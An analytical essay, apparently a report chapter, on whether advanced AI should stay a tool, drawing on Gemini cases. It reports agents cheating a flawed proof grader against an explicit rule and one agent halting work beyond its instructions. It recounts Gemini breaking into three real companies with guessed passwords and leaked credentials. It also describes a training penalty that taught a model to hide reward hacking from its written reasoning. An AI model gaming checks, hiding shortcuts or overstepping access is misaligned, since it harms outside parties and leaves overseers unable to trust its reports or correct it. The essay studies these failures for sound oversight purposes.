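Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, but 62 never found out that they could. Of the 38 that found out, 37% cheated.

The converts are the most interesting group because they began by following the rule. Some had seen false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the researchers' warning was a bluff. Others kept losing problems they were honestly working on to agents that had put in far less effort. A person might give either excuse, but the researchers had never withdrawn the rule, and these agents stopped following it once they saw an advantage in breaking it.

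A large group makes this kind of discovery much more likely. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding the flaw by itself, the chance that at least one of 100 would find it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After that, the agents didn't have to find it again, because the library the researchers had built to spread successful methods also spread this one.

### Why the protests failed

The whistleblowers tried to stop the cheating. Prover-beta filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and said it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho called the whole conference "a sham" on the public message board. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems. Other agents suggested fixes to the grader.

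None of this worked, because the agents had no tools for blocking a false solution. The researchers had given them a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. The problems might have run out before anyone could read a complaint and act on it. A boycott could even have made matters worse by leaving more problems to the agents that were cheating.

Prover-beta also went beyond its instructions when it went on strike. The researchers had asked it for proofs. They hadn't asked it to police the other agents, or to stop work until it was satisfied with how they ran the contest. Most people would much prefer prover-beta's behaviour to prover-theta's, but someone who had given prover-beta an urgent job would have come back to find it unfinished because the agent had decided to stop.

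The percentages come from a single run with one model and one faulty grader, so they are weak evidence of how often Gemini agents cheat in general. The 100 agents also read the same library and reacted to each other, so they were not independent trials. A second run might have had no cheating if no agent had noticed the flaw, or much more if one had noticed it in the first five minutes. Prover-phi also suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, meaning whether they do what people want, and that suspicion may have affected its behaviour.

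The explanations for the converts' behaviour also deserve some caution if they rest on what the agents wrote. In the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. An agent's stated reason for cheating may therefore not be why it cheated.

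### Three real companies

The false proofs harmed nobody outside the experiment, but Gemini had already broken into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player has to break into a computer system and retrieve a piece of information. Gemini's target was software belonging to a fictional company inside a test environment, but the company had the same name as a real one. Gemini also had internet access, which Irregular hadn't intended.

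In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. Sabin reports that it stopped as soon as it recognised that the companies were real. It reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had contacted the companies and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. Irregular said it had since fixed every problem it knew of on its side.

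This case differs from the swarm because Gemini was told to break in. It used the kind of method the exercise called for, against the wrong target. It was no more rebelling than a locksmith who is hired to test the locks at one Smith & Sons and opens the door of another. Kerns attributes the incident to human error, which seems right about how it started. The same faults in Irregular's tests led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models, so the cause wasn't specific to Gemini. A source also told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

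Human error explains only part of what followed. People supplied a name and an open connection, but Gemini found the login details, inferred that they might be useful elsewhere, and tried them. Irregular presumably wanted it to find its own methods, since a security exercise is a poor test of a model that has to be told each step. An ordinary scanning program pointed at the wrong network could also cause trouble, but it would probably stop after its fixed list of checks. Gemini could keep looking for a way in, which made a mistaken address much more serious.

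The way the break-ins ended is partly reassuring. Gemini stopped when it recognised whose systems it was in, even though it hadn't reached its goal. An agent built only to finish the exercise would have carried on. But the safeguard that worked was Gemini's own judgement, and it worked only after Gemini had got in. An approval step before the first login outside the test environment would have given a person the chance to stop it earlier. Irregular notified the laboratories in late July, about two months after the break-ins.

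### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

People can overrule an agent's choice only if they know about it. One way to find out is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Kavukcuoglu has presented this as a reason to trust Google's agents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, describes how a training mistake made such reasoning less informative.

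The mistake concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. For example, a model might write a program that passes every test but doesn't work in ordinary use. Google penalized such shortcuts, and in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

A penalty meant to encourage honesty could instead teach a model to hide its shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and an honest attempt earns 6 on average, because it sometimes fails. If the model loses 5 points whenever its reasoning mentions the shortcut, an openly discussed shortcut earns only 5, less than an honest attempt. But a shortcut the model never mentions still earns 10, the highest score of the three.

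Something like this seems to have happened. In the passage Cheng quotes from the report, language related to hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model's reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The two changes together are worse than either figure suggests. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

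| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a researcher who measured only the language would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, Google found that the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the silence, although other differences between the two runs could have contributed. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the 36.4% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. It is better evidence about the training method, and Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise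 what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's results for Argon itself are more encouraging. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring when the company put it in situations designed to tempt it to. In rare cases during training, though, it did try to game its grading.

This matters because sabotage would be worse than most kinds of cheating. An agent that disables a monitor could prevent people from noticing many later failures, while a faked proof is only one false result. The tests can cover only the opportunities to misbehave that Google's researchers thought of, and a model might behave better if it recognised a test, as prover-phi may have done. Even so, Argon didn't take the opportunities it had to escape supervision.

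Tests for sabotage, however, would probably have missed the problem in the small run, where the model learned to write less informative reasoning because training had rewarded it for doing so. It didn't attack a monitor or switch anything off. A model can therefore pass the sabotage tests while its reasoning gradually becomes less useful to the people who read it.

### Was anything more than a fault involved?

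Gemini broke into three companies, but that alone doesn't show that it is anything other than a faulty tool. Faulty tools can do harm without having a plan, as when a car's brakes fail and someone is killed.

These systems went wrong differently from a car with failed brakes, which has stopped doing something it was built to do. Prover-theta was good at its job. It was looking for ways to get solutions past the grader, and it found one that no person had chosen. Gemini likewise chose its own route into the three companies, even though people had chosen the goal. On the five tests, these cases mostly fail on who chooses the steps.

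A system can choose a new means and still be a tool, though. A chess program finds moves its programmers never considered. AlphaEvolve was working to improve a score and once got a high one by changing what "length" meant, yet the researchers who studied its users still compared it to a microscope. The model in Google's small training run was much the same, since it learned whatever earned the most reward.

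Besides a score, the 14 cheating agents had a plain-English instruction that ruled out what they did. Five of them hesitated before ignoring it, so they apparently understood that it applied to their choice. This makes the swarm the strongest of the three cases against the idea that people direct these systems by telling them what they want. The break-ins are weaker evidence against that idea, because Gemini stopped when it recognised the mistake, but they affected people outside the test the most.

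On a more relaxed reading, all three cases are ordinary engineering errors. People made the first mistake each time, by writing a weak grader, leaving a connection open or applying a penalty too broadly. They also found the errors, changed the security tests and published the lessons from the other two cases. All of this happened in research, testing or training, where a company should want its errors to happen. On this reading, the 100 agents would have looked like diligent mathematicians if the grader had been better, and the experiment mainly shows that researchers should build better graders.

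Much of this is right, and publishing embarrassing results counts in Google's favour. But repairing the grader would remove only one opportunity to cheat, without changing how the agents respond to the next flaw. Agents doing real work will often meet flawed checks, such as a form that accepts the wrong date or a test that passes a broken program. The claim that people found the error also needs qualifying. In the swarm, agents found and reported it during the run, but no person responded in time.

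Correcting problems after the fact works well as long as people are close enough to the work to notice them. Google's October report found that people still are, at least in AI research, where parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. It found no significant speed-up of the research process as a whole. But if one of the agents now running experiments for the next Gemini took a shortcut without reporting it, the false result could affect how Google trains the next model before anyone noticed.

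## Should advanced AI be kept a tool, and what pushes developers towards agents?

Tool AI is the proposal to build advanced systems that answer and predict but leave action to people. The simplest argument for it is that a person might notice a problem before acting. If Gemini could only have suggested passwords, a person would have had to type them in and might have noticed that the three companies were real. The debate began long before Google sold an agent, so today's systems offer some evidence about who was right.

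### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Holden Karnofsky set out the proposal in 2012, when he helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to a small organisation that wanted to make AGI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster with such an AGI at more than 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the design. He argued that a small mistake in its goals could be catastrophic and that nobody would get a second try.

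Karnofsky preferred AI that works like Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then explains that action to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out.

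The proposal assumes that programmers can separate calculation from action, and that a system that only reports its calculations has no reason to deceive anyone. It also assumes that people can understand the advice well enough to judge it, and that advice alone would be useful enough.

Google's browser agents support the assumption that the two steps can be separated. The model only proposes each click, and other software performs it, so Google could easily make that software wait for the user's approval every time. But approving 50 clicks might take the traveller longer than booking the table herself.

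Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool could recommend what data to gather. People might later let it take some steps without review, once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. Google has loosened the rules for its browser agents in a similar way, for example by letting Gemini press "buy" once the user confirms. Each change may be sensible, but if people keep loosening the rules, the tool eventually becomes an agent.

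### Is advice safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, thought the proposal sounded simple only because it was in English. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he pointed out that a general adviser would need four abilities that nobody knew how to build: working out what the user wanted, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan among far too many to check, and explaining that plan. A mistake in any of these could make the advice dangerous.

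He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the planning would be. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. An adviser that could beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. So a powerful tool would need much of the same machinery as a powerful agent, and its builders would need much the same safety expertise.

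The explanation could go wrong too. If designers rewarded the adviser for good outcomes, it might tell the user something false that led to one. If they rewarded it for making the user happy, it might learn to manipulate the user's feelings. Chatbots already have a mild form of this problem. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), Iason Gabriel, the Google DeepMind philosopher who led the 2024 study of assistants, argues that flattery is the most efficient way for an AI to win approval. His work has influenced how Google trains Gemini. An AI can flatter users without access to a browser or a bank account, so taking away its ability to act wouldn't prevent flattery.

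Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. His example was an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when people can't verify how the protein would fold. AlphaFold has since made predictions of that kind routine. Biologists can't confirm them by reasoning alone, but they can test a structure in the laboratory, and AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part. Similarly, the Lean language can check mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore much stronger where nobody can run an easy test, as with a plan for a country's economy over the next 20 years.

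Karnofsky had argued that AGI would naturally begin as a tool because most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer rearranges its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. He added that Hassabis, who was then raising money for DeepMind, didn't consider tool AI the obvious solution. This account is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the idea, but it fits the plan Hassabis remembers taking to investors, which didn't promise an AGI that would only give advice.

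### Why agents might win anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that companies might not keep building tools even if tools were safer, because agents are worth more to their users and also learn better.

People usually want a result. A driver who asks for directions would rather just be at the destination, which is why a self-driving car is worth more than a map. A person who has to approve each step also slows the work down. Computer engineers calculate the effect with Amdahl's law:

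speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the machine becomes. Suppose the agent spends four minutes on the traveller's booking, and she spends one minute reading its requests:

| Agent's speed | Agent's time | Her time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 seconds | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 10 times faster | 24 seconds | 60 seconds | 84 seconds |
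| 100 times faster | 2.4 seconds | 60 seconds | About 62 seconds |

As long as she takes a minute, a faster agent can make the booking at most five times quicker. If the agent were ten times faster, her minute would be 71% of the total, so a company that wanted to save more time would have to ask her less.

Nobody would mind the extra minute for a dinner next Thursday. The argument is stronger for a company running thousands of tasks an hour, or a trader competing with machines. Branwen adds that human checks can stop helping. In chess contests where each team combined people and programs, the people at first improved the play by choosing among the programs' moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

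But chess is a special case because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program may soon be better than the traveller at finding tables, but it can't settle whether she would rather spend the money on dinner or on a taxi to the airport. The chess example is a good reason to leave the individual steps to machines, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the goals.

Branwen argues that a system learns more when it can choose what to try next than when it gets a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo reached professional level by copying people's games, then became superhuman by playing itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can choose to give advice and do nothing else. This works only if the agent has learned when to hold back. The agents that cheated on their mathematics problems had a clear instruction to hold back, and 14 of them ignored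 it.

SIMA 2 supports the argument about learning, because it improved a great deal by practising. But a system can learn by acting and still be a tool when people use it. Someone can ask a Go program that trained on millions of its own games to comment on a single move, and it will do only that. AlphaFold became superhuman without choosing any experiments. So Branwen gives a good reason to let AI act during training, preferably somewhere it can do no harm, but not much reason to let it act on its own afterwards, for example by spending money. The economic argument better explains why Google would allow that.

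### General ability without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thought both sides had paid too much attention to the idea of a single artificial mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that a large collection of AI services could together become able to do almost anything. A service produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time (Alignment Forum, *AI Services (CAIS)*). In one of Drexler's examples, a translation service could be better than any human translator and know a vast amount about the world, but still only translate.

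The collection of AI services would be general because one of its services would be to develop new ones. If someone needed software to plan bus routes, other software could build it. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any agent rewriting itself. Agents would exist too, but as products for particular jobs.

This gives Drexler an answer to Branwen. Competition does push companies to automate tasks, but in his view it gives them little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Google gains a lot by letting AlphaEvolve schedule work in its data centres, but it would gain much less by letting AlphaEvolve decide whether Google should stay in the search business, because directors make that decision too rarely for speed to matter.

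Much of Google DeepMind's work looks like Drexler's picture, since AlphaFold, Genie and AlphaEvolve each do one kind of job. But Kavukcuoglu is moving the laboratory towards one general approach, and Gemini now runs most of the agents. This doesn't refute Drexler, because one model can do many limited jobs, and the limits matter more than the number of models.

The limits are clear when Gemini books a dinner, because the job ends with the booking. A Spark schedule has no time limit and can go on reacting to emails until someone cancels it. Google could fix this fairly easily by making schedules expire. The agents that choose experiments for the next Gemini are a harder case. They have a budget, but choosing which research to pursue starts to look like strategy. Drexler also accepts that good AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, so other safeguards would still be needed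 under his approach.

### Current proposals for limiting agents

The most developed successor to Karnofsky's idea is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Training would reward good explanations instead of pleasing or imitating people, which is meant to avoid the problem of the flattering adviser.

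Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block it if the chance was too high. In the security test that went wrong, Scientist AI might have estimated a 5% chance that a login page belonged to a real company. With a limit of 1%, the software would have blocked Gemini's first attempt, even if nobody was watching.

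This could solve much of the problem of tired or absent supervisors, but only if the estimates are accurate. An agent that tries thousands of approaches may eventually find an action that the supervisor wrongly considers safe, much as prover-theta found a flaw in the grader. The plan also assumes that other people will keep building agents. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors.

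Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would allow AI agents, but not fully autonomous ones. Their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code without human limits. It cites a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people caught the error by checking other warning systems. On this view, the approval steps in Gemini's browser agents are worth keeping even if they are annoying. The Minecraft agents, which wrote and ran their own programs, come closer to what Mitchell and her colleagues oppose, although researchers could stop them.

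Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold has high intelligence and a self-driving car has a fair amount of autonomy, but neither has all three. Aguirre would limit the computing power available for training and running AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. He calls the systems he would allow "Tool AI".

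Aguirre wants powerful tools instead of AGI, while Hassabis wants AGI and calls it the ultimate tool. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires intelligence and generality, so autonomy is the only one of Aguirre's three properties he could leave out. However, Google is adding more autonomy to Gemini every few months.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. By contrast, a bomb can't decide whom to kill, and a printing press can't write a book. His argument fits Gemini when it picks a restaurant, but it fits AlphaFold poorly, so it goes too far as a claim about all AI. "Levels of AGI", a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests another objection, which is that people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Harari could reply that the company usually makes that choice, and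 that an update can turn someone's tool into an agent overnight.

Hassabis doesn't deny that AI is becoming more autonomous, so he and Harari seem to disagree more about whether "tool" is still a useful name for AI than about what it will do. Legg has also taken the problem of control seriously. He told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and that a rival's call to slow, but not pause, the release of new models was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

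### A society of agents

In a September 2026 essay from inside Google, Bratton and colleagues raised a different difficulty by arguing that AGI may come from many agents, people and institutions working together. They compare this to earlier major changes in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular animals and plants. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, describes the idea of one gigantic machine mind as "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

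The September essay, quoted in Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), describes even a single agent as a temporary collection of models, memories and software that "appears singular, but is a multitude". Much of a group's intelligence would come from its "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms", and a well-organised group of weaker models could often beat a stronger model working alone. A person, an AI or a mixture of the two might fill a role in the group.

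Drexler also expected general ability to come from many systems. But his services work on tasks that people set, while in this essay people are also members of the network. That makes it hard to say who the user is. When one person asks Gemini to find a restaurant, that person is the user. But if 500 agents belonging to 80 companies arrange a shipment together, they may all follow their owners' instructions and still produce a result that no owner wanted.

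Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 mathematical agents supports the claim that organisation matters, since the same agents might have achieved a much better result under better rules. Neely, an Australian adviser on AI governance, concludes that a named person should be responsible for the whole system, including the connections between its agents.

The essay may be wrong about how AGI will arrive. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another essay from the DeepMind Institute, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and self-improvement. So coordination may matter more after AGI than before it. The problem of responsibility exists either way, because groups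 of ordinary agents can already do things that nobody asked for.

The essay isn't company policy either, since the DeepMind Institute describes its publications as "conversation starters" that "should not be read as Google's official view". Still, Manyika co-wrote it, and of the options he gave Hassabis in *Daedalus*, it comes closest to "something altogether different".

### What competition does to Google

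If Branwen's economic argument is right, a company in a race will move towards agents whatever its leaders would prefer. Google's position in the summer of 2026 shows how strong that pressure can be. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American news site Semafor, Google's July results showed quarterly revenue up 24% to $120 billion and cloud revenue up 82%. At that rate, Google takes in the equivalent of LawZero's $30 million about every half an hour. But the same account reports that Google spent so much on equipment that its free cash flow, the money left after such investment, was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

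Negative cash flow pushes Google to earn more from AI, but not necessarily from agents. Its lag in programming is better evidence of a push towards agents. Google's models were about six months behind the best at programming, which was using most of the available computing power. Programming is where customers most often let agents work for long periods, so a company can't catch up there by selling a better chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had already found 30 widely used agents on the market, and *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes a general shift among AI developers to systems that need little human intervention.

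Google's pricing is consistent with this, since the company moved Spark from its most expensive plan to a free service in only about six months. The paid plans earn money from agents directly. The free version probably matters more for keeping people from switching to a rival's assistant, because someone who uses Gemini for all their schedules, passwords and restaurant bookings would find it tedious to leave.

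In August, when Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job, Nolan reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in science and engineering. Alphabet's shares fell about 5%.

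Not all of this should be read as pressure to build agents. People change jobs for many reasons, Alphabet is an investor in Discovery Loop, and Google has since released several Gemini 4 models. Dean gave a more useful explanation when he said that working outside a public company would leave the team free to make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interests. A public company that delayed a popular agent for safety reasons would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders, perhaps just as a rival released one.

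Hassabis has complained about the race himself. According to 虎嗅网, he said that OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto Google's lawn and that this was wartime. At Stanford, he also said he would rather have built AGI slowly. These remarks make it more believable that he wants AGI to be a tool, but they make his description less useful as a forecast because he doesn't control the race.

Karnofsky's answer to the argument from competition was that anyone who released a powerful AI as an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring common sense about safety and should be stopped. He was imagining a single reckless decision, but Google has made dozens of small decisions, most with an approval step attached. It would be hard to point to one that a security service should have prevented.

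Competition can also push developers to keep agents controllable. An airline that fears many mistaken bookings can block agents, and a business customer may refuse to buy one that it can't stop. Google loses money and trust when its agents make mistakes. But these pressures work best on failures that customers can see, and a traveller won't complain about an agent's choice of restaurant if they never find out there was a better one.

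### The best case for calling AGI a tool

Calling AGI a tool makes most sense as a promise about who AI should serve and who should make the decisions. A civil servant has more expertise than the minister, drafts the policy and carries it out, and is clearly an agent. But in a democracy the minister decides, and the civil servant isn't supposed to pursue a rival programme. Someone could call AGI a tool in the same spirit while knowing that it will plan and act.

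This reading answers Harari's objection fairly well, because a promise about authority doesn't become false when the system gets cleverer. In practice, calling AI a tool also keeps responsibility with people, because a company can't blame a tool for what it did, any more than a builder can blame a crane. And it gives engineers a reason to build an off-switch before anyone needs it.

The promise that "people decide" still needs to specify which people. It could mean the user, Google, the public or a government, and they will often want different things. In a 2020 paper, Gabriel argued that the hardest part of aligning AI is settling who gets to choose its values.

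Google's record shows why a general promise isn't enough. One condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 was that Google wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google has since agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, 虎嗅网 reports. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune. There may have been reasonable arguments for each decision, but in both cases nobody outside Google could stop it from departing from what others thought it had promised.

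The statement that AGI could be "the ultimate tool" is even weaker. Hassabis's July essay now appears on the institute's website under a notice that the essays there aren't Google's official view, so readers can't hold the company to that statement.

A binding promise to keep AI a tool would have to be specific enough that people could tell if Google broke it. For example, Google could promise that Gemini will never spend a user's money unless the user has approved that purchase, and refund any unapproved purchases. At present, Google says the agent is designed to pause, and makes the user responsible for mistakes. American law caps what cardholders owe for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, which gives banks a strong reason to prevent fraud. A similar rule for agents would make Google, rather than the user, pay when a careless approval step lets a purchase through.

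Someone outside the company would also have to check its agents. The standards body that Hassabis proposes could test whether they ask before taking irreversible actions, as well as whether they deceive people. Its tests would matter much more once companies had to pass them before selling a model. Google could also publish each change to its approval rules in advance, so that users would know when Gemini would start making a decision they used to make.

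Agents that work on the next Gemini need outside oversight more than agents that book restaurants. A customer can see a wrong booking, but nobody outside Google can see which experiments the agents chose or which results a person checked. Inspectors would need access to those records and the authority to make Google return a decision from the agents to its researchers.
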